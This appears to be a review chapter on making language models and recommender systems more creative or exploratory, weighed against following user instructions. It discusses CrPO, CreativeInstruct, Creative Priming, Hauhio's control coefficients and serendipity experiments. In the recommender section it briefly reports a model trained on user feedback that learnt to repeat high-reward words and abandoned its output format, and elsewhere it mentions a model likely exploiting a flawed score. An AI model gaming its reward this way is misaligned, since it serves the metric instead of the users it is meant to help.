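By contrast, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* that instruction training makes small models' output more novel. They studied SmolLM and SmolLM2, whose entire pre-training data is public, so they could search it for the closest match to anything the models wrote.

For each answer, a search program fetched the 100 most similar passages from the training data, and a more precise program compared them with the answer piece by piece. The researchers divided the resulting similarity score by the typical score for comparable reference text, usually written by people. A score of 1 means the answer resembles the training data as much as the reference text does, and a higher score means less novelty. To keep nonsense from counting as novel, they used only correct answers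 to mathematics and factual questions, and rewritten passages that stayed close enough to a reference. On all three tasks, the outputs of the instruction-trained SmolLM2 models were less similar to the training data than those of their base versions.

The study's filter for correct answers was imperfect. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base model said it is not harmful and scored 4.88. The instruction-trained model warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51, which is far more novel because lower scores mean greater novelty. The study counts both answers as correct, but its reference answer is that the gum passes through, so the novel answer is misleading at best. The models also answered different numbers of questions correctly. The larger SmolLM2 base model contributed 394 mathematics answers and its trained version 649, so part of the difference in novelty could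 come from the questions rather than the training.

Even if the result is sound, it doesn't contradict the others, because Davydov and colleagues measured distance from the training data and the other studies measured diversity. A model that answers every lighthouse request with output B, the sulking lamp, tells a new story but has no diversity. If it instead recited a different published picture book each time, its answers would be diverse but none would be new. Instruction training could therefore move a model's answers away from its training data while making them more similar to one another. Davydov and colleagues suggest that it teaches models to answer "in more diverse ways", but that goes beyond what they measured.

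Surprise to the user is a separate kind of novelty. The lamp model would delight the parent at first but bore them within days, while the reciting model could surprise them for months if they didn't know the books. None of these studies followed individual readers across successive answers.

### Weighting preferences by creativity

If preference training causes part of the problem, one remedy is to change what it learns from. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, or CrPO, start from direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to the same request x: a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The quantity to minimise for each pair is

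−w log σ(β log [p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x)]),

where p is the model in training, p₀ is the starting model and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The bracket grows as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, so minimising the loss widens the gap between them. In the ordinary method w is 1. CrPO replaces it with a weighted sum of four scores for the preferred answer: diversity, novelty, surprise and quality.

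Diversity is the answer's average distance in meaning from the other preferred answers to that request. Surprise is based on surprisal, as measured by another language model, and quality is a reward model's score. Novelty compares how far apart in meaning the answer's own words are with the same measure for the other preferred answers. Because the formula takes the absolute difference, an answer can count as novel if its words are unusually close in meaning or unusually far apart.

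In CrPO, a pair with a weight of 0.8 has four times the influence of a pair with a weight of 0.2, but the weight never changes which answer is preferred. The choice of raters therefore matters a great deal, and here the raters had scored answers to psychological tests for creativity. Even without special weighting, training on 42,058 of these pairs produced more novel, diverse and surprising answers than those of the commercial models in the comparison.

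The weighting added to this in most cases. In 320 blind comparisons on a sentence-completion task, people judged the version weighted by novelty, diversity and surprise more creative than every baseline, including GPT-4o. They preferred the model slightly less often when the quality score was added. The researchers also noticed that CrPO models were more likely to produce unsafe or toxic text, even when nobody asked for it.

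CrPO's quality scores come from reward models, which give one number for the whole answer. That number may fall only slightly when the model ignores an instruction, and it doesn't show why it fell. Other researchers got worse results. In October 2026, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, ran two models from the CrPO project on a mixture of creativity benchmarks. Compared with ordinary models, overall quality was 73 per cent lower for the version labelled as supervised fine-tuning and 81 per cent lower for the other. This suggests that much of the damage came from training on test answers and not from the weights in the formula.

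### Letting the base model write some of the words

*CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, August 2026) tries to recover the base model's variety without its unreliability. The method begins with two models writing one text together. At each token, a program checks how uncertain the next word is. The base model chooses when many words would do. The instruction-trained model chooses when the next word is fairly obvious, and it also handles punctuation and formatting. In the lighthouse story, the base model might decide what the lamp asks for, and the instruction-trained model would end the sentence properly.

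Sahu and colleagues produced 12,000 texts in this way from 4,000 writing requests, and put markers around the stretches that came from the base model. They then fine-tuned the instruction-trained model on the marked texts. Afterwards it worked without the base model, inserting its own markers and writing more freely between them. As a control, they trained another copy on the same texts without markers.

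To measure diversity of plot, they had a language model reduce each story to a diagram of its characters, places and events, replace the names with labels such as "Character1", and estimate what share of one diagram would have to change to produce another. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, this distance rose from 0.366 to 0.545. Human judges found the new stories more creative than the ordinary model's in 70.3 per cent of comparisons. Copies trained without the markers generally wrote worse. When Sahu and colleagues gave a CreativeInstruct model and an ordinary one the same further training in mathematics, the CreativeInstruct model scored about 5 percentage points higher on one test, presumably because it had tried a wider range of solutions.

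They say that the method does not sacrifice quality, and a reward model for writing agreed in four of the five models they tested. A language model also graded each story's relevance from 1 to 5, which is the nearest thing in these results to a measure of instruction-following. The relevance grades tell a different story:

| Model | Relevance before | Relevance after | Writing score before | Writing score after |
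|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 3.99 | 3.39 | 5.93 | 6.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 4.26 | 3.84 | 6.17 | 6.42 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 4.91 | 4.31 | 5.84 | 6.34 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 3.36 | 3.02 | 6.56 | 6.90 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 4.76 | 4.01 | 7.39 | 6.32 |

Relevance fell in every model. We can't tell from a single grade whether the stories broke a stated instruction or merely drifted off topic, but we would expect this combination of better prose and less attention to the request from a system that had started to write more stories like output C.

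### The creative paradox

Albalak and colleagues think any method that rewards a model directly for its creative answers will run into what they call the creative paradox. Suppose a model writes output B, and the parent is delighted. Rewarding the model makes B and similar stories more likely, so the better the reward works, the more stories about sulking lamps the parent will get. But B was valuable partly because it was new, and it stopped being new to the model as soon as the model had written it.

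Their remedy, published in November 2026, is to reward a short piece of advice, called the primer, instead of the story. A priming model reads the request and writes the primer. A second model, which stays unchanged during training, reads both and writes the answer. For a request about a time traveller arriving in a new era, one primer was advice to focus on a single object that should not exist there. The answer described an obsidian tablet with strands of glowing metal in its cracks.

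During training, the priming model writes eight primers for each request, and the answering model writes eight answers to each primer. Each primer then receives the reward

C × D₁ × D₂ × J × P₁ × P₂.

C measures the creativity of individual answers. D₁ measures how much the eight answers to one primer differ from each other, and D₂ how much they differ from the answers to the other primers. J is a language model's grade of the primer itself for qualities such as focus and faithfulness to the request. P₁ is the primer's distance from other primers for the same request, and P₂ is its distance from primers for other requests. Every factor lies between 0 and 1, and they are multiplied together, so a primer that scores very low on one can't make up for it on the others.

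To calculate C, the program takes each answer's average distance from eight of the original model's answers, multiplies it by σ(q + 5), where q is a reward model's score, and averages the results. This quality factor is 0.05 when q is −8, 0.993 when q is 0, and almost exactly 1 when q is 10. The formula therefore marks down bad answers but hardly distinguishes between good ones, so a slightly higher score for storm stories would no longer matter much.

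Albalak and colleagues tested Creative Priming on 100 NoveltyBench requests, generating 64 answers to each with Qwen3-8B. They discarded answers that were poor or too close to what the original model would write, then counted the distinct groups among the rest. Creative Priming produced an average of 22.8 groups, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that reward the answering model directly for quality, diversity and distance. A priming model trained with Qwen3-8B also worked with models it had not been trained with. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it raised the number of distinct groups before any filtering from 2.8 to 28.5, with slightly higher quality.

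Part of the advantage comes from using primers at all. Each of the 64 answers had a different primer, whereas the other methods answered the same request 64 times without one. But an untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote its own primers reached only 4.5, so the training also contributed.

It is less clear how far the results confirm the paradox. When the researchers gave the weaker rival more answers to learn from for each request, up to 64, its answers moved steadily further from the original model's but became more similar to each other. The paradox predicts this, since it holds that the model replaces its old most common answers with new ones. But quality was also lowest at 64, which looks more like a model learning to exploit a flawed score.

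The paradox isn't a strict one, either, because a reward that falls whenever an idea recurs does not encourage repetition, and both rival methods included one. Rewarding B might also teach a model something more general, such as looking for an object with a reason to misbehave. Conversely, a primer can become a cliché. If "give the equipment a grievance" works for lighthouses, the priming model is likely to recommend it for windmills, which is presumably why the reward includes P₁ and P₂. All the measurements used a fixed set of earlier answers, so they don't show whether the hundredth primed story would still be new to someone who had read the other ninety-nine. Albalak and colleagues propose that future work measure novelty against a model's growing history.

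A primer works like the parent's "no storms", but it can also conflict with constraints the parent cares about. A primer that recommended ending on an unanswered signal would lead to output C. The method partly guards against this because the reward model judges each answer against the original request, without the primer. In the final test, instruction-following is one of six fixed items on the judge's list, along with coherence, completeness, conciseness, clarity and surprise, and each request adds one to three items of its own. If all the items count equally, a story that ignored the request for a happy ending but was otherwise perfect could still score about 86 per cent.

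### Testing novelty and obedience together

Wang and colleagues designed their October 2026 evaluation to detect methods that increase novelty by sacrificing quality. They measured a text's novelty as the share of its four-word sequences that never appear in the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. They ranked the items in existing benchmarks by the combined novelty of the request and the answers, and calculated each model's average quality on the most novel quarter, the "long tail".

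There is some evidence that the tail is a good place to look. When the items in one creative-writing benchmark were divided into fifths by how unusual they were, the model rankings from the two most unusual fifths had rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.39 with a public ranking based on people's preferences in creative writing. The correlations for the other fifths were no higher than 0.15. Of ten methods tested for making models more creative, only a sampling method called min-p improved quality in the tail, and it made the answers less novel overall. Most of the others made the text more unusual but worse.

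This is a stricter test of quality than an average over ordinary requests, but for writing tasks the quality score is again a single number from a reward model. CS4, a 2024 benchmark that Wang and colleagues include in their collection, addresses the conflict between novelty and instruction-following more directly because it varies the number of constraints on a story. One request asks for a coastal town and flashbacks to the protagonists' youth. As the list grows, a model is less able to rely on a familiar plot, and a judge can check each requirement separately. CreativeBench does much the same for computer programs by adding one ban after another.

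Long lists of constraints also make small declines in instruction-following easier to detect. Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of meeting each constraint, independently of the others. With ten constraints, about 60 per cent of its stories will meet them all. If a method for increasing novelty lowers the chance to 85 per cent, that figure drops to about 20 per cent, although the difference would be easy to miss with only one constraint. Testing CrPO, CreativeInstruct and Creative Priming on such lists, and counting distinct stories only among those that meet every constraint, would show how much of their extra variety is useful to someone who wants all the constraints met.

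A model with a 20 per cent success rate might still serve the parent well if it wrote 64 stories in the background, because about 13 of them would meet every constraint. A program could reject stories over 200 words, and another model could check the endings. The system would then have to choose which of the 13 to show.

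## How much a creative tool should explore

Suppose 12 of those 13 stories are about storms and lost boats, which this parent has enjoyed before, and the other is output B, in which the lamp refuses to go to bed. The system exploits existing evidence of the parent's taste if it shows a storm story, and explores if it shows B. The parent may like B more or less than another storm story, and showing it is the only way to find out.

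Output B at least satisfies the request. A tool can also explore outside the request, for example by showing output C or a picture the user did not describe. Some researchers think a good creative tool should occasionally do this.

### Searching with a tool that doesn't always obey

*Enhancing Human Creativity with Aptly Uncontrollable Generative AI* (Hauhio, 2024) uses a formal model to argue for such tools. The model builds on Geraint Wiggins's Creative Systems Framework, which treats creativity as a search through a space of ideas. One set of rules defines which ideas the searcher is looking for, another determines how the searcher gets from one idea to the next, and a third is for judging how good each idea is. Hauhio treats the person using a creative program as the searcher, whereas in Wiggins's framework the searcher is the program itself.

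In Hauhio's model, a tool is a mapping from prompts to artefacts, such as pictures or texts. The user cares only about the artefact but can choose only the prompt, so they have to use a mental model of the tool to guess what each prompt will produce. This mental model usually improves with practice. Someone who has noticed that the word "cosy" always adds a fireplace can add or remove fireplaces at will. Even a perfect mental model doesn't guarantee control, because chance may affect the output or the tool may be unable to make what the user wants.

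Hauhio calls the set of artefacts that fit the user's goal C, and the set that the user finds valuable V. If A is everything the tool generates in one session, and vertical bars mean "the number of artefacts in", then

control coefficient = |A ∩ C| / |A|,

value coefficient = |A ∩ V| / |A|,

meaningful-control coefficient = |A ∩ C ∩ V| / |A|.

To measure these, the user has to state the goal before generating anything. Suppose the parent wants a cover picture for output B and writes down "the lighthouse at dawn, seen from the sea". An image generator makes 20 pictures, and the parent sorts them.

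| | Parent values it | Parent doesn't value it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the goal | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Doesn't fit the goal | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

The control coefficient is 14/20 (0.70), the value coefficient is 9/20 (0.45), and the meaningful-control coefficient is 6/20 (0.30). With a meaningful-control coefficient of 0.30, the parent has to generate about 3.3 pictures on average to get one that is both good and what they wanted.

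In 2021 Memo Akten borrowed the phrase "meaningful human control" from debates about autonomous weapons and applied it to creative AI, with three conditions: the system follows the user's intent, it is predictable, and the user can express themselves creatively through it. Someone who accepts whatever the machine proposes without thinking is only "button pressing". Hauhio represents the user's intent as a set C and self-expression as a set V, and measures predictability by how often the tool's output belongs to both.

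Frequency is a rough measure of predictability. If the generator spoilt every second picture, the parent would know which ones would be spoilt, yet the meaningful-control coefficient could never exceed 0.5. The coefficients also depend on the goal and the user's skill, so Hauhio asks researchers to report both. An experienced illustrator might get a coefficient of 0.60 with the same generator that gave the parent 0.30.

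### Three good pictures outside the goal

Suppose the three pictures the parent liked show the keeper asleep in a chair inside the lamp room, rather than the lighthouse from the sea. The parent may admire them and carry on, or may decide that the cover should be an interior after all. If the parent changes the cover, C contains different pictures. The parent's mental model of the tool also changes, because they have to learn which prompts produce lamp rooms.

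Hauhio counts both changes as transformational creativity. Both are modest compared with Schoenberg's, since the parent has only dropped a rule about one book cover.

If four of the 20 pictures show the lamp room, including the three that the parent liked, the control coefficient for the new goal is 0.20 and the meaningful-control coefficient is 0.15. By these measures the session went worse than before, even though the parent now has a better idea for the cover. A generator that followed instructions more closely might have drawn the view from the sea all 20 times and produced six good pictures. Its meaningful-control coefficient would also have been 0.30, but the parent would not have seen the lamp room.

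Hauhio calls a tool "aptly uncontrollable" if the user can guide it but it sometimes produces results they had not planned. The user must be able to guide the tool, because otherwise their goals would play no part in the result. Hauhio doesn't say what control coefficient would be apt.

Even a tool with a control coefficient of 1 can surprise people, since output B fits the request completely and is still something the user had not thought of. Hauhio says that uncontrollable tools produce more novel artefacts because they give users such unexpected things, which slightly overstates what a lack of control contributes. A picture outside C is useful instead because it shows the user that their goal ruled out something they would have liked.

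Hauhio argues, however, that people who want to express a particular idea need as much meaningful control as possible, and that a lower control coefficient makes more sense when they just want something new and good. Extra attempts cost money and use energy. If the uncontrolled outputs are also worse, they are unlikely to change anyone's goal, so the lack of control achieves nothing. A badly drawn picture can still contain a good idea, though, which the user might carry out with another tool. The paper proposes the coefficients without measuring them in real sessions, so it doesn't show how often users change their goals this way. A later section discusses whether a system may deliberately try to change a user's goal.

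### When trying something new pays

Hauhio compares controllability to the exploration–exploitation dilemma, the problem of when to try something new and when to stick with what works. A completely controllable tool leaves all the exploring to the user, while a completely unpredictable one explores constantly and gives the user no way to return to what they liked.

Suppose a story in the familiar style is worth 0.6 to the parent, on a scale from 0 to 1. An untried style has a 0.2 probability of being worth 0.9 and is otherwise worth 0.3. On average, the first story in the new style is worth 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.42, which is 0.18 less than a story in the familiar style.

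The benefit comes later. If the parent likes the new style, the system can keep using it, and each story is worth 0.3 more than before. If not, the system goes back to the familiar style and loses nothing further. The average gain on each later request is therefore 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. Over n requests, trying the new style once changes the total by

−0.18 + 0.06 × (n − 1).

The expected gain is zero for four requests and positive for five or more. A parent who will ask for only one story should get the familiar style. For a parent who asks every night for a month, the expected gain is 1.56 in total, or about 0.05 a story.

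The calculation assumes that one story is enough to judge a style and that the style's value never changes. The second assumption is especially likely to be false for surprising styles. If the new style loses 0.1 each time the system uses it, it is better than the familiar one for only two more stories. The average gain from those is 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.1), or 0.06, which doesn't make up for the 0.18 loss. But the parent can tire of storms too. Once a storm story is worth only 0.4, the new style is the better choice even for tonight, with an average value of 0.42.

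The value of exploring also depends on whether the new story replaces the familiar one. If the system shows both, the parent can choose the better one, which is worth 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.66 on average. Exploring then gains 0.06 on the first night, minus the trouble of reading a second story. That may be worthwhile for a 200-word story but not for a novel.

### What recommender systems have learned

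Services that recommend videos, songs or products also have to choose between the familiar and the untried, and their developers can test an answer on millions of people. The developers call the surprises they hope for "serendipity". *Bursting Filter Bubble* (Xi, Weng and colleagues, 2025) quotes a dictionary that describes serendipity as luck in "finding valuable or pleasant things that are not looked for".

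Hauhio uses Alison Pease and colleagues' account, in which serendipity has three dimensions: chance, value, and sagacity, the discoverer's skill. The image generator supplied the chance, but the parent had to see that a lamp room would make a good cover. Definitions for recommender systems require less of the user. Denis Kotkov and colleagues defined serendipity as a combination of relevance, novelty and unexpectedness, according to *RecField* (2026), a study of film recommendation. By that definition, a new album by a listener's favourite band isn't serendipitous, because it is relevant and novel but hardly unexpected.

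*Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues at Google, 2021) compared different ways of making a recommender explore. One method pushed the system to spread its recommendations more evenly over everything available. Another rewarded it for surprising people with items they enjoyed. In the live test, when someone enjoyed an item from a topic they had not interacted with for seven days, the researchers multiplied the system's usual reward, which depended on how the user responded to the item, by four.

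Multiplying the reward when an output is surprising, instead of adding a bonus, avoids rewarding surprising outputs that users don't value. Suppose a user ignores a surprising video, for a reward of 0, and enjoys a familiar one, for a reward of 2. With a bonus of 3 for surprise, the ignored video would score 3 and the familiar one 2, so the system would learn to recommend videos nobody watched. With multiplication, the ignored video would still score 0, and so would random words like output D.

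The researchers first tested the methods on records of past behaviour. In the table, accuracy measures how well the system picked out items people wanted. Diversity is the share of pairs of recommendations that came from different topics, and serendipity measures how often people enjoyed a recommendation from a topic new to them.

| Version | Accuracy | Diversity | Serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|
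| Original system | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 |
| More even spread | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 |
| Reward for enjoyed surprises | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 |

In live tests on a platform with billions of users, the more even spread did not significantly improve the company's measure of enjoyment. Rewarding enjoyed surprises did improve it over six weeks, and the gap between the number of topics explored by users who received this change and by other users grew. Chen and colleagues then marked the enjoyed surprises in each user's history so the system could act on them. Enjoyment rose again, and more of the users who had been active on one to four days a fortnight became regular users.

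Serendipity is the most plausible explanation for the difference, and Chen and colleagues interpret the results this way, though they call it a hypothesis. Diversity cannot explain the difference, because the two exploring versions were almost equally diverse. Accuracy cannot explain it either, because the original system was the most accurate of the three and the version with the reward still beat it. The kind of surprise also mattered, since enjoyment did not change when they rewarded the system for finding new creators instead of new topics.

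### Exploring with language models

A recommender that learns from people's clicks gets information only about things it has already shown them. Over time it can get stuck in a loop, recommending cookery videos because people watched the ones it recommended before. A language model can suggest something from outside the loop, because it has learned from other sources that people who like cookery may also like pottery.

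*User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google built such a system for short videos. A language model predicted a new interest from two of a user's existing ones. Some predictions had no sensible connection to what the user liked, so the researchers tried to improve the model with reinforcement learning from users' responses. The model quickly learnt to repeat words that had received high rewards, such as "cat", "BTS" and "toys". After 5,000 training steps, only 2 per cent of its answers were in the correct format, down from over 99 per cent.

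They solved the problem by separating the two jobs. The first model kept proposing new interests and produced five times as many as before. A second model, trained on the combined responses of many users, chose the ones people were most likely to enjoy. For people interested in photography and dogs, for instance, users' responses favoured nature documentaries over boats. In a live test, people watched and finished more of the recommended videos and took up more new interests. The second model made the recommendations slightly less novel, but they were still the most novel in the whole system.

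*Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes another live test at Google, which lasted more than 30 days. The system limited surprise by looking for videos on a different narrow topic from the last video but within the same broad topic. After a video about sailing, one about lighthouse engineering might count as serendipitous, but one about tax returns would not. Adding these recommendations significantly increased the number of people who spent more than ten minutes a day on the platform.

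The effects of exploring can be very small. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe each user's existing interests and invent related new ones. Over more than 30 days, watch time rose by 0.04 per cent, the number of active users by 0.03 per cent, and the number of topics people engaged with by 0.04 per cent. Someone who watches for an hour a day would watch about 1.4 seconds more. Across billions of users this adds up to a lot of viewing, but it doesn't suggest that the new interests made a large difference to many people.

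In the same experiment, videos that the system found through new interests appeared on people's screens 40.91 per cent less often than those it found through existing interests, but people who saw them were 13.6 per cent more likely to watch. The researchers conclude that the program that ranks videos before anyone sees them has difficulty bringing new topics forward. Alternatively, the ranking program may have let through only the strongest of the unfamiliar videos. Showing more would then add weaker ones and lower the share that people watch, so we can't tell from the 13.6 per cent figure how much more the system should explore.

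Xi and colleagues reported much larger percentages from the Chinese shopping app Taobao. Their system increased the proportion of displayed items that were serendipitous by 5.7 per cent, clicks on such items by 29.56 per cent and purchases of them by 27.6 per cent. These figures are large partly because serendipitous items are rare. If they made up 2 per cent of all purchases, a 27.6 per cent rise would add only about 0.55 per cent to the total. In a longer experiment, the total volume of transactions rose by 0.98 per cent.

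For Xi and colleagues, an item is serendipitous if the user clicks on it and has not seen anything from its category in their last ten days of visits. This is easy to count, but it doesn't measure what the user expected. Someone who has just moved house and sees their first garden hose may click on it without being surprised. By the same rule, a storm story would count as surprising again after ten nights of other stories.

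*Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) warns that the gap between such indirect measures and people's perceptions biases research. Replacing the user with a language model may not close that gap. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) compares film recommendations with exploration switched on and off, but a language model chose between the two lists in place of each user. According to Xi and colleagues, earlier research found that language models without special training do not judge serendipity as people do.

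### From a feed to a request

A user who dislikes a suggested video can scroll past it in a second, but a parent who receives output C instead of the happy story they asked for has to notice the ending, ask again and read another story. Users in the recommender experiments rarely had to undo anything, so the results apply much better to creative tools that offer an unexpected idea as an extra option than to tools that replace what the user asked for.

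A creative request also states a goal, but a person opening a video app usually hasn't stated one. In Hauhio's terms, a feed has a set V of things the user would value but often no set C of things that meet the goal, so it can move from cookery to pottery without departing from any goal. The nearest equivalent for the parent's request is to explore what it leaves open, such as the keeper's character or the shape of the plot. The success of pottery videos in a feed is not evidence that the parent would welcome a sad ending.

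Creative tools also have less feedback to learn from. Google could combine the responses of many users with similar interests, but a parent may rate only a few stories, each written for a different request. A low rating for a story about a sulking lamp could be due to the lamp, the sulking or one poor joke.

Some lessons carry over. A developer can reward surprise only in outputs that people like, and can let one model propose ideas while another selects among them. Creative Priming partly separates these two jobs, since one model suggests a direction and another writes. For a creative request, the selecting model would also have to reject proposals that break the user's instructions.

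Some people want something different from what their feed shows them but can't make a precise request because they don't know what they want. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, call this vague intent. One interviewee said, "I can't search for a hobby I haven't heard of". Their system, RED-REC, waits until someone has scrolled through about 20 posts and then describes what they have been looking at, for example 75 per cent food and fashion. It offers a few directions to click on, including "Surprise me with something completely new", and asks at most one further question. It then changes the feed gradually, replacing 20 to 30 per cent of the posts at each refresh.

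Xie and Qi tested RED-REC with 28 people, who started with feeds in which two or three subjects made up about 80 per cent of the posts. Half used RED-REC, and the other half had a chat window with the same language model, which responded only when they typed. The RED-REC users looked at posts from an average of 7.4 categories, against 4.1 for the chat group, and rated the experience higher for serendipity (5.72 against 4.31 out of 7). Only half of the chat group opened the window in the first five minutes, and some of the others said they hadn't known what to say.

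Part of the first result follows from the design, since a system that adds new categories to a feed will lead people to look at more of them. The groups also differed in two ways, because RED-REC both started the conversation and provided options to click on, and the options alone might have been enough to produce the result.

Both groups felt similarly in control, with average ratings of 5.14 for RED-REC and 4.89 for the chat window. Xie and Qi take this to mean that starting the conversation did not make people feel less in control. But with only 14 people in each group, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about half a point to a gain of one point on the seven-point scale.

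The options would suit a parent who is bored with bedtime stories but has no particular request. A system could offer a talking object, a story told backwards or a complete surprise. By clicking one, the parent gives the system permission to explore and tells it roughly where.

### Learning how much initiative a user wants

A system can also learn how much initiative to take. *Beyond Following* (Lin, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024) describes a story-writing system that took turns with a person. On its turn, the system could rewrite the first or second half of the story, or write a short review with a suggestion. The person then rated both the kind of help and the resulting text as good or bad. The rating for the kind of help made up 80 per cent of the reward, because the researchers mainly wanted the system to learn how each person liked to work.

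The system chose its actions by Thompson sampling, a common way of balancing exploration and exploitation. For each action, it kept a range of plausible approval rates, which was wide at first and narrowed with experience. Before each turn, it drew a random value from each range and took the action with the highest value. Suppose it had two actions, one untried and one that the user approved of the only time they saw it. If the system started by treating all approval rates as equally likely, it would still choose the untried action a third of the time. After four approvals of the other action and no complaints, this would fall to a sixth. Exploration therefore declined as the system learned, without anyone having to decide when it should stop.

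In the experiment, 39 people used this system for ten turns and a version that chose its actions at random and did not learn for another ten. The researchers asked them to concentrate on the beginning of the story and leave the rest to the system, which received no information about this arrangement. Afterwards, 69 per cent said that the learning system had learnt to collaborate with them, but 51 per cent said the same of the random one.

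The ELIZA effect, which Hauhio describes, may explain this. Noah Wardrip-Fruin uses the term, which comes from the name of an early chatbot, for users' initial belief that a system is more intelligent than it is. Some participants in the story experiment apparently took any text that built on their own as a sign that the system was learning, although both versions used the same language model to write it.

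When asked which system they would recommend more, 17 participants (43.6 per cent) chose the learning one, 8 (20.5 per cent) chose the random one, and the rest had no preference. Lin and colleagues report this difference as highly significant (p < 0.001), but their figure is consistent with a test that treats the random system's share as a fixed number instead of another result from the same small group. If the 25 participants with a preference had chosen by tossing coins, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11 per cent of the time. The learning system did not do significantly better on ease of collaboration or story quality.

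One participant preferred the random version because its suggestions were more interesting, while the learning system had hardly worked on the second half of the story. With only ten turns, the system has little time to recover from a misleading start. If someone dislikes the first two endings, it may learn to avoid suggesting endings, when the person only wanted a better one.

Research on designing game levels gives more support to adaptation. Guzdial (2024), in *Human-AI Interaction Generation*, reviews several studies of tools that generate parts of a level while a person designs it. In one, people built *Super Mario Bros.* levels in turns with an AI partner. They had no significant preference among three partners that did not adapt, but they noticed and preferred one that learnt from how they responded to its additions. In a tool for a drumming game, more advanced adaptation led to a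 greater variety of finished levels, so learning a person's habits need not make the results more alike. Guzdial also cites a study in which adaptation did no better than random behaviour, and says that researchers do not yet know what distinguishes this case from those where adaptation helped.

People can also dislike a tool because it offers ideas too often. Guzdial's team built a puzzle editor called Anhinga that generated variations of a puzzle whenever the designer changed it. Designers found the generator easy to use but significantly preferred the editor without it, perhaps because the constant suggestions overwhelmed them. They also thought the puzzles they made without the generator would be harder for players, although objective measures indicated the opposite. Writers may therefore welcome good suggestions more at the end of a paragraph than at every keystroke.

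### Letting users set the limits

A creative tool can let users set how much initiative it takes instead of inferring what they want. *Customizing the Balance between User and System Agency in Human-AI Co-Creative Processes* (Moruzzi and Margarido, 2024) proposes a set of controls for this. The user decides whether the AI only makes suggestions or acts on its own initiative, whether its contributions should please or provoke, whether it may overwrite the user's work, and who judges when the work is finished. For people who don't want to choose each setting separately, Moruzzi and Margarido combine the settings into six characters.

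| Character | Initiative | Style | May overwrite? | Who decides it is finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Suggests | Pleasing | No | User |
| Inspirational source | Suggests | Provoking | No | User |
| Idea challenger | Acts | Provoking | No | User |
| Colleague | Acts | Pleasing | No | Both |
| Quality control | Acts | Pleasing | Yes | Both |
| Director | Acts | Provoking | Yes | AI |

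The first three settings allow eight combinations. The six characters cover all but the two in which the AI only suggests but may also overwrite, which would make little sense.

These controls separate how surprising the AI's ideas are from what it may do with them. The inspirational source and the director both provoke the user, who can ignore the first but has agreed to follow the second. With the inspirational source, a parent could see the sad story next to the happy one they asked for, while the director might give them only the sad one. Users can therefore get more surprise without accepting less control over the finished work.

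Moruzzi and Margarido have not yet tested the characters with users, and they acknowledge that busy people may not want to think about settings. They suggest asking users a few questions at the start, or choosing a character based on their behaviour, although the second option again requires guessing what people want.

The right amount of exploration may also differ from person to person. In *Beyond Serendipity*, Moribe (2026) argues that showing people unfamiliar things does not ensure that they will understand or appreciate them. In Moribe's experiment, each person built a playlist with an AI partner that had its own musical tastes, and the two recommended songs to each other. People's interests expanded more with a partner whose tastes were close to their own than with the standard system. Moribe suggests that the best distance between the two sets of tastes may vary and that systems may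 need to adapt it to each user.

The same person may want different amounts of initiative at different times. Xie and Qi asked 12 people whether an AI should comment on their feed only when asked, after several minutes of browsing, or after every refresh. Nine preferred the middle option, but people wanted more initiative when they were browsing idly and less when they were doing something focused, such as comparing products. The parent might likewise enjoy an idea challenger on Sunday afternoon, while planning a book of lighthouse stories, but want only an assistant at bedtime. A profile built from their Sunday sessions would be a poor guide to what they wanted at bedtime on Monday, but they could change a visible setting in a second.

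## How people respond to surprising and dissenting AI

To choose between an assistant and an idea challenger, the parent has to guess how they will react to each. Researchers have tested people's reactions to surprising stories, to unexpected suggestions and to AI that disagrees with them. Almost none of these studies gave people something that went against their own request, so the findings are more informative about outputs like B than about outputs like C.

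### Creative but not enjoyable

In *Creativity Is Not Enjoyment*, a Kyoto University study, Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026) asked 115 people to each read one of 12 short stories written by Gemini 3.0 Pro. The stories covered three topics, including a night shift in a Japanese convenience store, in four tones: surreal, melancholic, witty and clinical. Readers first rated how much they enjoyed the story and how creative it was, on seven-point scales. They then answered eleven detailed questions about things such as surprise, empathy and logic, and rated its creativity again.

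Sathya and colleagues found a correlation of 0.757 between the first creativity ratings and enjoyment. They also split the enjoyment ratings and the later creativity ratings into high and low. Sixteen readers found their story creative but not enjoyable, while only four found it enjoyable but not creative. They conclude that creativity does not reliably lead to enjoyment, and even call the two "orthogonal", or independent.

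That is much too strong for a correlation of 0.757, which means that either rating accounts for about 57 per cent of the variation in the other. The imbalance between 16 and 4 shows only that readers were more willing to call a story creative than to say they enjoyed it. Altogether, 64 readers gave high ratings for creativity and 52 for enjoyment, which is the same difference of 12. The imbalance might disappear with a stricter cut-off for creativity.

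The researchers then estimated how well each component predicted the two ratings with the other components held constant. The table gives the weights from their four-component model. Resonance covers emotional impact, empathy and whether the story was thought-provoking, and value covers engagement, style and logic.

| Component | Weight for creativity | Weight for enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.31 | −0.03 |
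| Resonance | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Value | 0.18 | 0.28 |
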